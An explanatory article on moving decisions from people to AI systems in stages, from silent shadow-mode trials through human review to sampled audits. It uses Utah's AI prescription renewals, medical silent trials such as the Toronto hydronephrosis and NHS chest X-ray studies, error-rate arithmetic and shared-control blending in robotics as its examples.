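# Handing decisions from people to AI in stages, from shadow mode to full control

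## What it means to hand over a decision in stages

Staged handover means moving a decision from people to an AI system in steps, with checks at each one, instead of switching the system on for every case at once. Typically, the AI first runs silently alongside the people who decide, then advises them, then decides while they check, and sometimes ends up deciding alone. A stage is a period with a fixed rule for what the AI may do and what people must check. Stages differ mostly in decision authority, the power to make a decision take effect without another party's approval. A promotion gate is the evidence and sign-off an organisation requires before it gives the AI more authority.

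Prescription renewals are a useful example because they are ordinary and the US state of Utah plans to hand them to AI in stages. A patient with high blood pressure has run out of refills and wants another 90 days of the same tablets. Someone has to judge whether the drug still suits her by checking whether her dose has changed, she has new side effects, or she has started another medicine that reacts badly with it.

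### One renewal, stage by stage

When people decide alone, a physician reads the request to renew a prescription and authorises or declines it. The authorisation takes effect when it reaches the pharmacy, where a pharmacist who sees a problem can hold it and ring the practice. The physician's check may be light. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, argued that clinicians often renew with no patient contact or after a standard set of questions. It made this argument in the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and it has an interest in describing the work as routine.

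In shadow mode, called a silent trial in medicine, the AI receives the same live request as the physician and records what it would have done, but nobody acts on the record. The physician still puts the renewal into effect, and the AI can't start or stop anything. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng explains in his letter *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum* that the saved outputs don't directly help the doctor or patient, but they let a team measure the AI's performance before giving it more to do.

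With AI advice, a physician sees the AI's suggestion and then makes her own decision. The AI can influence that decision but has no authority over it, because she can ignore the suggestion.

In prior review, the AI decides first, and a physician approves or blocks its decision before it goes to the pharmacy. Under the Utah agreement, physicians do this for the first 250 patients. The physician still has formal authority, but her job has changed from making decisions to checking them. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

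Authority passes to the AI at the stage of retrospective review. Under the Utah plan, the AI sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reads them afterwards. The physician can no longer stop a renewal, only try to undo it by phoning the patient or the pharmacy. The pharmacist can still stop it by passing it to a physician, and the patient can do so by asking for a physician at any point.

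Under a sampled audit, physicians never see most renewals. In Utah's last phase, reviewers check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. At this stage, a reviewer has more power over the system than over individual cases. She can report a pattern of errors and press for a rollback, which is a return to an earlier stage with more human authority.

At the stage where an AI decides alone, there is no scheduled human check. A pharmacist or patient can still object to a particular renewal, and whoever runs or licenses the system can switch it off. The Utah plan does not include this stage. It ends with people checking a sample of the AI's decisions, and the state can terminate the agreement at any time. The scheme is still small. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

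Few organisations go through all seven stages in order. Utah's three phases begin at prior review. Ng's list has five entries, and one of them, partial automation, divides decisions by case rather than over time. The AI decides the cases in which it has high confidence and hands the rest to a person. The share it decides without a person is its coverage. Some stages are also impossible in some settings. Ng gives the example of a system that must choose an advertisement within 100 milliseconds, which leaves no time for anyone to approve it. Most of the range between shadow mode and AI alone is blended control, in which both a person and an AI affect the outcome.

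### Levels of automation

The idea that automation comes in degrees is decades older than present AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) considered how much control the operator of remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms should leave to a computer. They described ten levels. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action, or carries one out if the person approves. A little higher, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and above that it acts and then reports. At the top, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

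AI advice, prior review and retrospective review all have recognisable precursors on that scale. Shadow mode fits badly because it gives the person no help, which puts it at the bottom, even though the computer works out an answer to every case.

A later model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) handles this better. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the renewal, acquiring information means reading the label on the pill bottle and querying a prescription database. Analysing it means checking for interactions and side effects. The decision is whether to renew or refer the patient to a physician, and the action is sending the renewal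 to the pharmacy. In shadow mode the AI can do everything except that last step, so a long run can yield plenty of evidence about the AI's analysis and choices, but none about what happens once it acts.

Shadow running came out of engineering practice. Software teams copy live traffic to a new version of a program and compare its answers with the old version's before any user depends on it. Makers of driver-assistance systems, of which Tesla is the best known, have applied the idea to cars. While a person drives, the software works out what it would do, and engineers study where its choices differ from the driver's.

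These scales describe levels but don't give rules for moving between them. Parasuraman and colleagues offer criteria for choosing a level, chiefly the effect on the performance of the people involved, then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. These criteria don't specify how many cases, with how few mistakes, would justify moving a system from review before it acts to review afterward.

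### Counting errors

Any such rule needs a way to count mistakes, and a few measures are usually enough. In an invented example, an AI screens 1,000 renewal requests, and a panel of physicians with full records later determines which ones were unsafe to renew.

| | Unsafe to renew | Safe to renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the request | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| AI renews | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

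A flag counts as a "positive". The 95 safe requests that the AI flagged are false positives, which waste a physician's time and delay a patient. The 5 unsafe requests that it renewed are false negatives, which can injure someone. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe requests that the AI flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe requests that it renews, here 855 of 950, also 90%. The base rate is the share of all requests that are unsafe, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

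The base rate matters more than people tend to expect. Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, about a third, although the AI is "90% accurate" by every measure above. If just 1% of requests were unsafe, only 9 of 108 flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. High overall accuracy can also hide a failure to catch unsafe requests. A program that renewed everything would catch none of them, yet it would be right in 950 of 1,000 cases, compared with the AI's 900.

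A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. If a test were repeated on 100 samples, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval is roughly 88% to 92% for the specificity of 90%, which is based on 950 cases, but 79% to 96% for the sensitivity, which is based on only 50. A test therefore provides the least information about rare cases, which are usually the dangerous ones. A batch of 250 requests with the same base rate would contain about a dozen unsafe ones, and an AI that caught 11 of 12 could have a true sensitivity from about 65% to 99%.

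The table also depends on a panel that knows the right answer. Often no such panel exists, so the organisation compares the AI's decisions with the reviewing physician's. This gives an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two decisions match, whether or not they are right.

### The argument for stages, and what it assumes

The main argument for handing over a decision in the usual order of stages is that it gives an organisation a chance to find each kind of fault while the fault does little harm. In shadow mode, a wrong answer does not affect the patient. Under prior review, it takes up a few minutes of a physician's time. Under retrospective review, a patient may already have the wrong tablets, though the Utah agreement limits the harm by capping each renewal at 90 days. Under an audit that samples 5 to 10% of cases, a recurring fault will happen ten to twenty times, on average,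 before a reviewer sees an affected case.

The other argument for handing over decisions in stages concerns trust. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that a model should gain autonomy through accumulated evidence and the results of real reviews, not automatically once it performs acceptably. They propose three levels: the AI monitors and raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes a limited direct part in operations under supervision. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) apply the same thinking to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and compare the path to the development of self-driving cars. They want each increase in autonomy to be based on "demonstrated reliability".

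That principle is hard to disagree with, but it does little to show that staging works. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with a customer-service email agent and state that the example is not an empirical evaluation. Zabolotnii and colleagues ask for "sufficient" confirmation before the second level and "convincing" confirmation before the third, so the decision to advance depends on how those words are defined in numbers.

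Caution has drawbacks too. Ng warns that too little automation can harm a project as much as too much. Doctronic's proposal cites rural Utah, where some counties have no primary care provider. For patients there, each additional month of physician review may mean another month of slow renewals.

The argument for handing over a decision in stages assumes that an AI's behaviour at one stage predicts its behaviour at the next. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from state officials to the medical licensing board, relies on this assumption. The officials write that the AI must show consistent safety under prior review before retrospective review begins, and must prove safe in both phases before sampling replaces full review.

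The assumption is reasonable up to a point. The requests in March will look much like those in February, and moving the physician's check from before the renewal to after it does not by itself change what the AI computes. But the organisation needs to measure the AI's own error rate, before anyone corrects it. The AI in the table wrongly renews 5 unsafe requests in 1,000. If the reviewing physicians catch 4 of those 5, one unsafe renewal reaches a patient under prior review, but all five do under retrospective review. A good safety record under prior review reflects both the AI's work and the physician's, and after promotion the physician no longer checks renewals in time to prevent harm.

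Utah's officials seem to have seen this, since the letter describes a procedure for analysing every disagreement between the AI and the reviewing physician and scoring it for risk. But the procedure would miss the fifth renewal, which is recorded as agreement because the physician also got it wrong.

Other things can also change between stages, including the AI itself. Doctronic's proposal includes training the system on clinical outcomes and updating its guidelines as it runs, so the software audited by sampling may differ from the version physicians checked in the first 250 cases. The mix of patients may change, which is a form of distribution shift, and reviewers may grow less attentive. Once the AI acts, its actions can alter the cases it later receives.

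Handing over a decision can also lose other benefits of the old procedure, and comparing the AI's decisions with people's would not reveal that loss. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Those visits would disappear even if an AI matched the physicians on every renewal.

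An organisation that hands over decisions in stages has to answer two questions. The first is how to show, at each step, that the AI decides at least as well as the people whose authority it takes over. The second is what a series of these checks can miss even when the AI passes every one.

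## How shadow mode works and what silent trials have found

Shadow mode gives an organisation its first evidence of how an AI handles that organisation's own cases as they arrive. Before a silent trial, developers have usually tested the AI on old cases that were already collected, cleaned and labelled. Live cases can arrive incomplete or turn out to be a kind the AI wasn't meant to handle, and the right answer may not be known for weeks. Most published examples of shadow mode come from hospitals.

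### The procedure

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York ran a silent trial in 2024 that illustrates most of the steps. The AI, EAGLE, predicts from a scanned microscope slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which helps determine the patient's first drug. The hospital normally checks for the mutation with a rapid test that takes about two days, then with genetic sequencing that takes two to three weeks. Both use up tissue from a very small biopsy. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether EAGLE could make some of the rapid tests unnecessary.

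Before the trial began, the team used earlier samples to choose two cut-off scores. EAGLE's answer would count as negative below the lower score and positive above the higher one, and samples in between would still get the rapid test. If the team had picked the cut-offs after seeing the trial's results, it could have chosen whichever ones made the AI look best.

The next step is to copy live inputs to the AI. Software checks the organisation's records for eligible cases and sends copies to the AI without disrupting normal work. PACS-AI, a platform for running imaging AI that six Canadian institutions have installed, typically checks a hospital's image archive every 60 seconds and fetches a scan once it is complete. It also records failed jobs. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92 of 607 jobs failed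 at the Montreal Heart Institute in June and July 2026, all because the scan contained no images of the type the AI needed. If a team left such jobs out of its results, its reported accuracy would cover only the cases its AI could process.

The team also has to keep the AI unchanged for the length of the trial. If developers improve it halfway through, the results combine two versions and don't show how well either one performs. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken et al., 2026) describes software for running silent trials in pathology, which three institutions have used with EAGLE. The software stores the model's name and version with every result. It also skips any slide it has already submitted to the same version, so that repeated searches of the archive don't count a patient twice.

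The system should log each of the AI's answers, with the time, before anyone knows what the human decided. Nobody can then change the answer to match the human's decision, and the team can see whether it would have arrived in time to be useful. EAGLE's results were ready a median of 44 minutes after the laboratory registered the sample, compared with about 49 hours for the rapid test.

During a silent trial, staff must not see the AI's output. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, an AI predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital, and its predictions were stored where clinicians couldn't see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers 1,052 admissions over six months of the trial.

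The team then needs the true answer. For EAGLE, it came from sequencing the same block of tissue, a method that depends on neither the AI nor a pathologist's opinion of the slide. The sequencing result arrives weeks after the prediction, so someone has to link the two reliably. STEP gives each run an identification number and attaches later information to it.

Last, people review the cases the AI got wrong. Some of EAGLE's false positives were tumours with mutations in other genes with related effects. The EGFR-positive tumours it gave low scores included samples that were mostly blood, with little tumour tissue. This analysis can be more useful than the overall score because it suggests which cases the AI should pass to someone else.

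### The hydronephrosis trial

An older trial, at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, found a much larger gap between retrospective and live performance. It concerned hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. In some infants it goes away without treatment, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell these cases apart, doctors typically repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve catheters and radioactive tracers. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery.

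Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the AI gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that the AI ranks every obstructed kidney above every unobstructed one, and 0.5 is what a coin toss would achieve. The AUC measures how well the AI ranks cases without using a cut-off, while sensitivity and specificity measure how well it classifies them once someone has set one.

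The AI had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images that the developers had held back for testing. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the AI on the ultrasound images from each visit and later recorded who had surgery. The AUC was 0.50 on these 523 kidney scans from 150 patients. At the chosen cut-off, the AI classified every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was perfect and its specificity was zero.

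Kwong and colleagues suspected that three changes had caused the drop in performance. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. And the new images were png files, while the original ones were processed jpegs. The researchers first gave the AI each patient's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, which raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then converted the new images to jpegs, which raised it to 0.85, so most of the drop came from the change in file format.

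| AI and test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, held-back images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original AI, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, first silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, images saved as jpegs, first silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Same design retrained, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found the correction by testing options on the same scans. To address this, they retrained the AI on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, and 0.92 for a version that used images alone, so including the age and side made little difference.

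Despite its good AUC, the AI would raise many false alarms. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed obstructed kidneys that needed surgery. At 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity, the AI would flag about 365 scans, of which about 73, or one in five, would show obstruction. It would clear about 345, of which about two would show obstruction. The AI might therefore be useful for sparing infants further tests, but a flag would be a poor reason to operate. Kwong and colleagues also counted repeated scans of the same child as independent cases, so these figures are less certain than they would be if each scan came from a different child.

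A retrospective test probably could not have found this fault, because the held-back images had the same format as the training images. In ordinary use, clinicians would presumably have noticed fairly soon that the AI was recommending surgery for everyone. A fault that affected only some recommendations could have lasted longer and done more harm.

### What can spoil the evidence

If staff see the AI's output, their decisions are no longer an independent comparison. DeepRV, one of the PACS-AI models, grades how well the right side of the heart is pumping. With its help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6%, and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. The improvement is welcome in care, but it means the AI's answers influenced their readings, so comparing those readings with the AI's in a shadow run would overstate agreement.

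Showing staff the AI's output can also change what happens to the patient. If staff at Great Ormond Street had seen a prediction that a child would stay five days, they might have planned the discharge for day five and made the prediction come true. But if a nurse acts on an AI's warning and prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

Asking staff for feedback on output they have seen doesn't solve this. Over 13 weeks, clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute gave 638 ratings, of which 78.1% were positive, but the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports the AI models returned. Kadoury and colleagues point out that clinicians look at flagged and disputed cases more often than at cases where everyone agrees, so the agreement rate is a biased estimate of accuracy.

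Some organisations keep the AI's output hidden from part of the staff after the rest have started using it. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, did this with AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians of possible errors during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the tool ran in shadow mode for clinicians in the comparison group, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

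Testing on archived cases can also give the AI data that would have arrived too late for real use. A researcher who takes yesterday's cases from an archive may include a blood test result that reached the record hours after the decision, or a corrected version of an entry that was wrong at the time. The AI's task is then easier than it would be in real use.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured this effect in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), using a model at University of Michigan Health that estimates each inpatient's daily risk of catching *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. The hospital's research archive received data a day to a week late. For the silent run, they built a separate feed with a delay of under eight hours and applied the model to 26,864 hospital stays over a year. The AUC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's archived records.

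Either the patients or the data feed could have caused the drop. To separate the two, the researchers waited until the archive had caught up, extracted the same year's cases from it, and ran the model again. This time the AUC was 0.783. The gap then splits into two parts:

(0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The first bracket is the effect of changing the year while keeping the archive as the source, and the second is the effect of switching to the live feed while keeping the same patients. By this measure, the later year's patients were slightly easier for the model to rank, and the live feed accounted for the whole loss. Information about medication mattered most. In an analysis of the first half of the trial, replacing live medication histories with archived ones raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787.

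These differences are small, and the 95% interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so chance alone could explain it. The result was also different for calibration (whether predicted risks match how often the event happens), where the change of year caused most of the decline. I think the study is good evidence for the method of separating the two causes, but weak evidence about which cause usually matters more.

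The feed also failed on 10 days of the live run, and most of the patients whose live and archived scores differed sharply had been in hospital during a long stretch of days with missing data.

Even when the data and blinding are sound, a shadow run can mislead if the AI is scored against a poor stand-in for the correct answer. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, but they acknowledge that surgery also depends on the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. An AI would therefore score well if it had learned a surgeon's habits, and would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with the surgeon.

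Human decisions can contain many errors. Gotkine (2024), in *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs*, reports on a Danish study of chest X-rays in which routine radiology reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, judged against expert readers. If a silent trial used those reports as the correct answers, it would mark the AI wrong for finding many of the abnormalities that the radiologists had missed.

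### Chest X-rays at five NHS sites

A large British trial had to deal with this problem. Chest X-rays are the world's most common imaging examination, and many health systems take a long time to report them. If an AI could reliably pick out the normal ones, radiologists could read the others first. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which silently tested a commercial product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five National Health Service hospital sites over 12 months.

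The AI processed 63,083 X-rays of adults. It classed 50,661 as abnormal and 12,422, or 20%, as normal. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97% and its specificity was 35%, so it classed as normal only about a third of the X-rays with a normal comparison label. Of the X-rays it classed as normal, 94% had a normal comparison label.

The remaining 6% amounts to roughly 750 X-rays that the AI classified as normal but that were labelled abnormal. Language-processing software had produced the labels, and experts who reviewed the disagreements found 412 labelling errors. Among the rest, they identified 31 clinically significant misses, most of which involved abnormalities that were subtle or partly hidden by other structures in the image. Without the expert review, the trial would have considerably understated the AI's performance.

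Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05% (31 of 63,083 X-rays). For a decision about triage, it is better to divide by the 12,422 X-rays that the AI called normal, because only those would wait longer. That gives 0.25%, or about one in 400. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long these X-rays would wait and whether a radiologist would still read them.

Even one in 400 may be too low, because the expert review, like Utah's procedure for prescription renewals, covered only disagreements. It could not catch abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The Danish figure suggests that radiologists miss enough for this to matter. A team can estimate how many abnormalities both missed by having experts reread a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed, or by checking later whether any of those patients were diagnosed.

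The benefit was also modest. The AI and the radiologist both classified the X-ray as normal in 18.5% of cases, so at most about a fifth of X-rays could move down the queue.

### How researchers usually run silent trials

Few published trials check individual disagreements. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria for a silent trial. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer reported checking the AI's outputs against a clinical ground truth at the site (the best available evidence of what was wrong with the patient). Those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked.

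Researchers in these trials also paid relatively little attention to the people who would use the AI, or to how they would work with it. The Toronto trial is a partial exception. Kwong and colleagues designed the interface with clinicians and patient representatives, and found that getting a prediction took under a minute. In their survey of families, 68% of the 44 respondents supported the use of AI in their care, and some of the others worried that it would replace their contact with the doctor.

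Silent trials vary partly because there are no formal guidelines for them. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials concentrated on measures that weren't clinically useful. Her co-author Melissa McCradden wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine.

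McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which is trying to write the missing guidance. The project is reviewing current practice, interviewing people who have run silent trials and surveying experts, according to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025). It proposes a broader exercise, the "translational trial", that would also examine how people use the tool, how it fits into the hospital's operations, its cost, and the legal and ethical problems it raises. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) adds that hospitals could use the silent period to check whether the AI is fair to different groups of local patients, choose cut-offs and involve patients.

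This would fix some gaps, but staff can't show how they would use an AI whose output they never see. Researchers can test the interface on old cases or in simulations, as long as the clinicians treating current patients don't see the AI's output. However, a simulation will only partly predict how staff behave on a busy ward.

McCradden has called the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", in University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*. If many AI tools fail at this stage, and teams are less likely to write up the ones they abandon, then the 75 published trials probably make silent trials look easier to pass than they are. Much of the argument for silent trials also comes from people who run them, including McCradden, who co-wrote the Toronto study. The drop from 0.90 to 0.50 is still persuasive, because the researchers were reporting the failure of their own AI.

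### From the background into use

A well-run silent trial can show that the inputs arrive and that the AI returns answers in time, and it can measure how well a particular version performs on recent local cases. EAGLE's AUC in its trial was 0.890 on 197 samples, almost the same as the 0.896 on earlier samples of the same kind. Depending on the cut-offs, the hospital could have skipped between 18% and 43% of its rapid tests. Statistical tests are needed to judge whether 197 samples are enough to call the new procedure as accurate as the old one. The result applies only to samples from the original tumour, because the team left out samples from cancer that had spread, on which EAGLE had done worse.

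Some questions remain unanswered however long the trial runs. In lending, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the AI's decision on that case can't be checked against an outcome. For a software agent that takes a series of actions, shadow mode can record the first action the agent would have taken, but not the situation that action would have created.

A silent trial also can't show whether an AI's correct answers would help anyone, even if it measures the AI's accuracy perfectly. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues report on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS hospitals. It compared care with and without immediate AI prioritisation of chest X-rays requested by family doctors, a use close to the one Storey and colleagues had in mind. Radiologists reported the prioritised X-rays sooner,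 but patients weren't diagnosed with lung cancer significantly faster (44 and 46 days in the two groups). In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, explains that the delay came after the report, in steps such as telling the patient and booking a scan.

Faults can also appear when people first use a system. When Penda Health began showing AI Consult's alerts to clinicians, staff who sat in on visits found that many clinicians' systems were running slowly and the feedback wasn't arriving in near real time. Testing before the launch had not revealed the problem.

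## Ways of sharing decisions between a person and an AI

When shadow mode ends, the AI's output starts to affect real cases, usually while people still make many of the decisions. An organisation can share decisions between people and the AI in four main ways. It can route each case to the AI or a person depending on how confident the AI is, combine their two judgments, have one review the other, or randomly assign some cases to the AI.

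| Arrangement | What goes in | Who prevails in a conflict | How the AI gains weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by confidence | The case and the AI's confidence score | Whoever receives the case | The AI needs less confidence to keep a case |
| Combining judgments | Two judgments of the same case | Neither outright, since the weights settle it | The AI's judgment gets a larger weight |
| Review | One party's decision, which the other checks | The reviewer, if the check comes before the decision takes effect | People check fewer cases, or check them later |
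| Canary release | A random share of cases for the AI, the rest for people | The AI in its share, people elsewhere | The AI's share grows |

Many systems combine these methods. Utah's AI routes some renewal requests to a physician, and physicians also review the renewals it approves. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, an AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram.

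### Routing by confidence

Under routing, the AI decides cases where its confidence score is above a cut-off the organisation sets, and people decide the rest. Online platforms use this arrangement when they automatically remove posts above a certain score. The two parties never openly disagree, because only one of them decides each case. The drawback is that nobody sees the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

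Let c be the AI's coverage, r its error rate on the cases it decides, and h the human error rate on the rest. Then:

total error rate = c·r + (1 − c)·h

Both r and h usually change when c does, because moving the cut-off changes which cases each party gets. In an invented example, an organisation has 10,000 cases, 7,000 easy and 3,000 hard. People get 2% of the easy cases and 8% of the hard ones wrong, while the AI gets 1% and 15% wrong.

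| Who decides | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| AI decides easy cases, people decide hard ones | 70 | 240 | 310 |
| AI decides everything | 70 | 450 | 520 |

In the middle row, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.031, or 310 errors in 10,000 cases. The AI has a 1% error rate over 7,000 real decisions. If the organisation then gave it the remaining 3,000 cases and expected the same rate, it would predict 100 errors in total but get 520, because the AI's record, though accurate, covered only easy cases.

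The human error rate is also misleading, because it rises from 3.8% to 8% when the easy cases go to the AI, although people are working exactly as well as before. A manager who compared the AI's 1% error rate with that 8% would conclude that the AI should take over the remaining cases.

Before moving cases to the AI, the organisation needs to compare the AI's error rate on those cases with the human error rate. If the cases make up a share d of the total, moving them changes the overall error rate by d × (AI's error rate on them − human error rate on them). For the hard cases, this is 0.3 × (0.15 − 0.08) = 0.021, or 210 more errors per 10,000 cases overall.

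Monitoring the AI's average error rate would give a late warning. The AI could take on 1,700 of the hard cases and still have an average error rate of 3.7%, just below people's 3.8% across all cases. By then, total errors would have risen from 310 to 429, more than if people had handled every case without the AI.

One precaution that takes little extra effort is to keep the AI in shadow mode on the cases it passes to people, so that it builds a record on hard cases before it has any authority over them.

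The Danish chest X-ray study, described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), shows the same effect in real data. Researchers tested how many X-rays an AI could report as normal without a radiologist. Experts had labelled 1,231 of the 1,961 X-rays as having notable findings and the other 730 as having none. The AI cleared 24.5% of those 730 at the strictest cut-off, where its sensitivity was 99.9%, and 52.7% at the loosest, where its sensitivity was 98%.

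These figures imply that loosening the cut-off raises coverage from about 9% to 21% of all X-rays. At the strict cut-off, the AI clears about 180 X-rays, about one of them wrongly. At the loose one, it clears about 410, about 25 of them wrongly. So the AI missed a finding in roughly one in ten of the extra 230 X-rays, compared with about one in 180 at the strict cut-off.

The looser cut-off may still be acceptable, because radiologists miss findings too. At these cut-offs, the AI had fewer critical misses than the hospitals' own reports. But when the researchers set the AI to the same sensitivity as those reports, its misses were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, the study's lead author, concludes that an AI reporting alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the standard of care. The formula above counts every error equally, so an organisation whose errors differ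 this much in severity should weight them by the harm they do.

Staffing can also determine coverage. Andrew Ng's *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum* lists the availability of people to help as one factor in choosing how much to automate. If the organisation in the example has staff for only 2,000 cases, the AI has to take 1,000 hard ones. Total errors are then 70 + 150 + 160 = 380, the same as with people alone.

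A cut-off based only on the AI's confidence also ignores how well people would do. If people got 20% of the hard cases wrong and the AI got 15% wrong, giving those cases to the AI would reduce errors even if its confidence was low. Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to predict how likely the person and the AI are to get each case wrong, then send the case to whichever is more likely to be right.

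### Combining two judgments

Combining gives both parties influence over the same case. Robotics has a well-developed version, called shared control, because a person with a joystick and a computer can steer the same wheelchair at the same moment. The usual starting point is a weighted average, which *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) traces to work by Dragan and Srinivasa in 2013:

u = α·u_AI + (1 − α)·u_human

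Here u_human is the person's command, such as a steering angle, u_AI is the AI's command, and u is the command the motors receive. The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the AI does. Routing is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1.

According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), the hard part is usually choosing α, the weight given to the robot's input, because it depends on the task, the user's skill and intentions, and how uncertain the robot is. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), α rises as the robot becomes more confident about what the user is trying to do, up to a limit of 0.8. With this limit, the user always has some influence, but the robot can still outweigh her. If she steers 20° left and the robot steers 20° right, at α = 0.8 the result is 12° to the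 right.

*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for training robots through human corrections, uses the same kind of weighted average as the previous design, which can favour a confident robot in a conflict. *BlenDAgger* instead shifts control towards the person when her command differs from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when she makes a large movement with the controller. It also smooths changes in α so that she has time to react.

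The main objection to averaging is that two safe actions can have an unsafe average. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) makes this argument about wheelchairs and other vehicles that people ride in. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar, and any direction within 10° of straight ahead hits it. The person steers 20° left and the AI steers 20° right. Either direction would miss the pillar, but averaging them with equal weights sends the wheelchair straight into it.

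Unequal weights can cause this too. In this example, the wheelchair collides at every α from 0.25 to 0.75. Someone handing over control by raising α in small steps would therefore start and finish with a safe wheelchair but have collisions in between. Trautman's later *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that such failures occur even when no obstacle is moving, and that it can be very hard to predict when they will occur.

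Trautman also shows what averaging assumes. He represents the AI's preferences as a bell curve around its best action, with a variance σ that is small when the AI is sure. A second bell curve, centred on the person's command, penalises departures from it, and its variance γ is large when the designer tolerates big departures. Multiplying the two curves gives a third, whose peak is the weighted average with

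α = γ / (γ + σ)

For instance, if γ is 3 and σ is 1, the AI's weight is 0.75. Averaging is therefore a reasonable rule when each party has one best action and other actions get steadily worse the further they are from it.

This assumption fails near the pillar, where the AI's preferences have two peaks, one on each side, with a dangerous region between them. A single bell curve loses the information that the AI would also accept going left. Trautman's alternative keeps both peaks and looks for the action with the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person, so when the person steers left, the AI helps her go left.

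Trautman proves that averaging is generally suboptimal by that joint measure. The proof is less decisive than it sounds, because he chose the measure and his method needs a good model of the person and the surroundings. But the pillar example doesn't depend on it.

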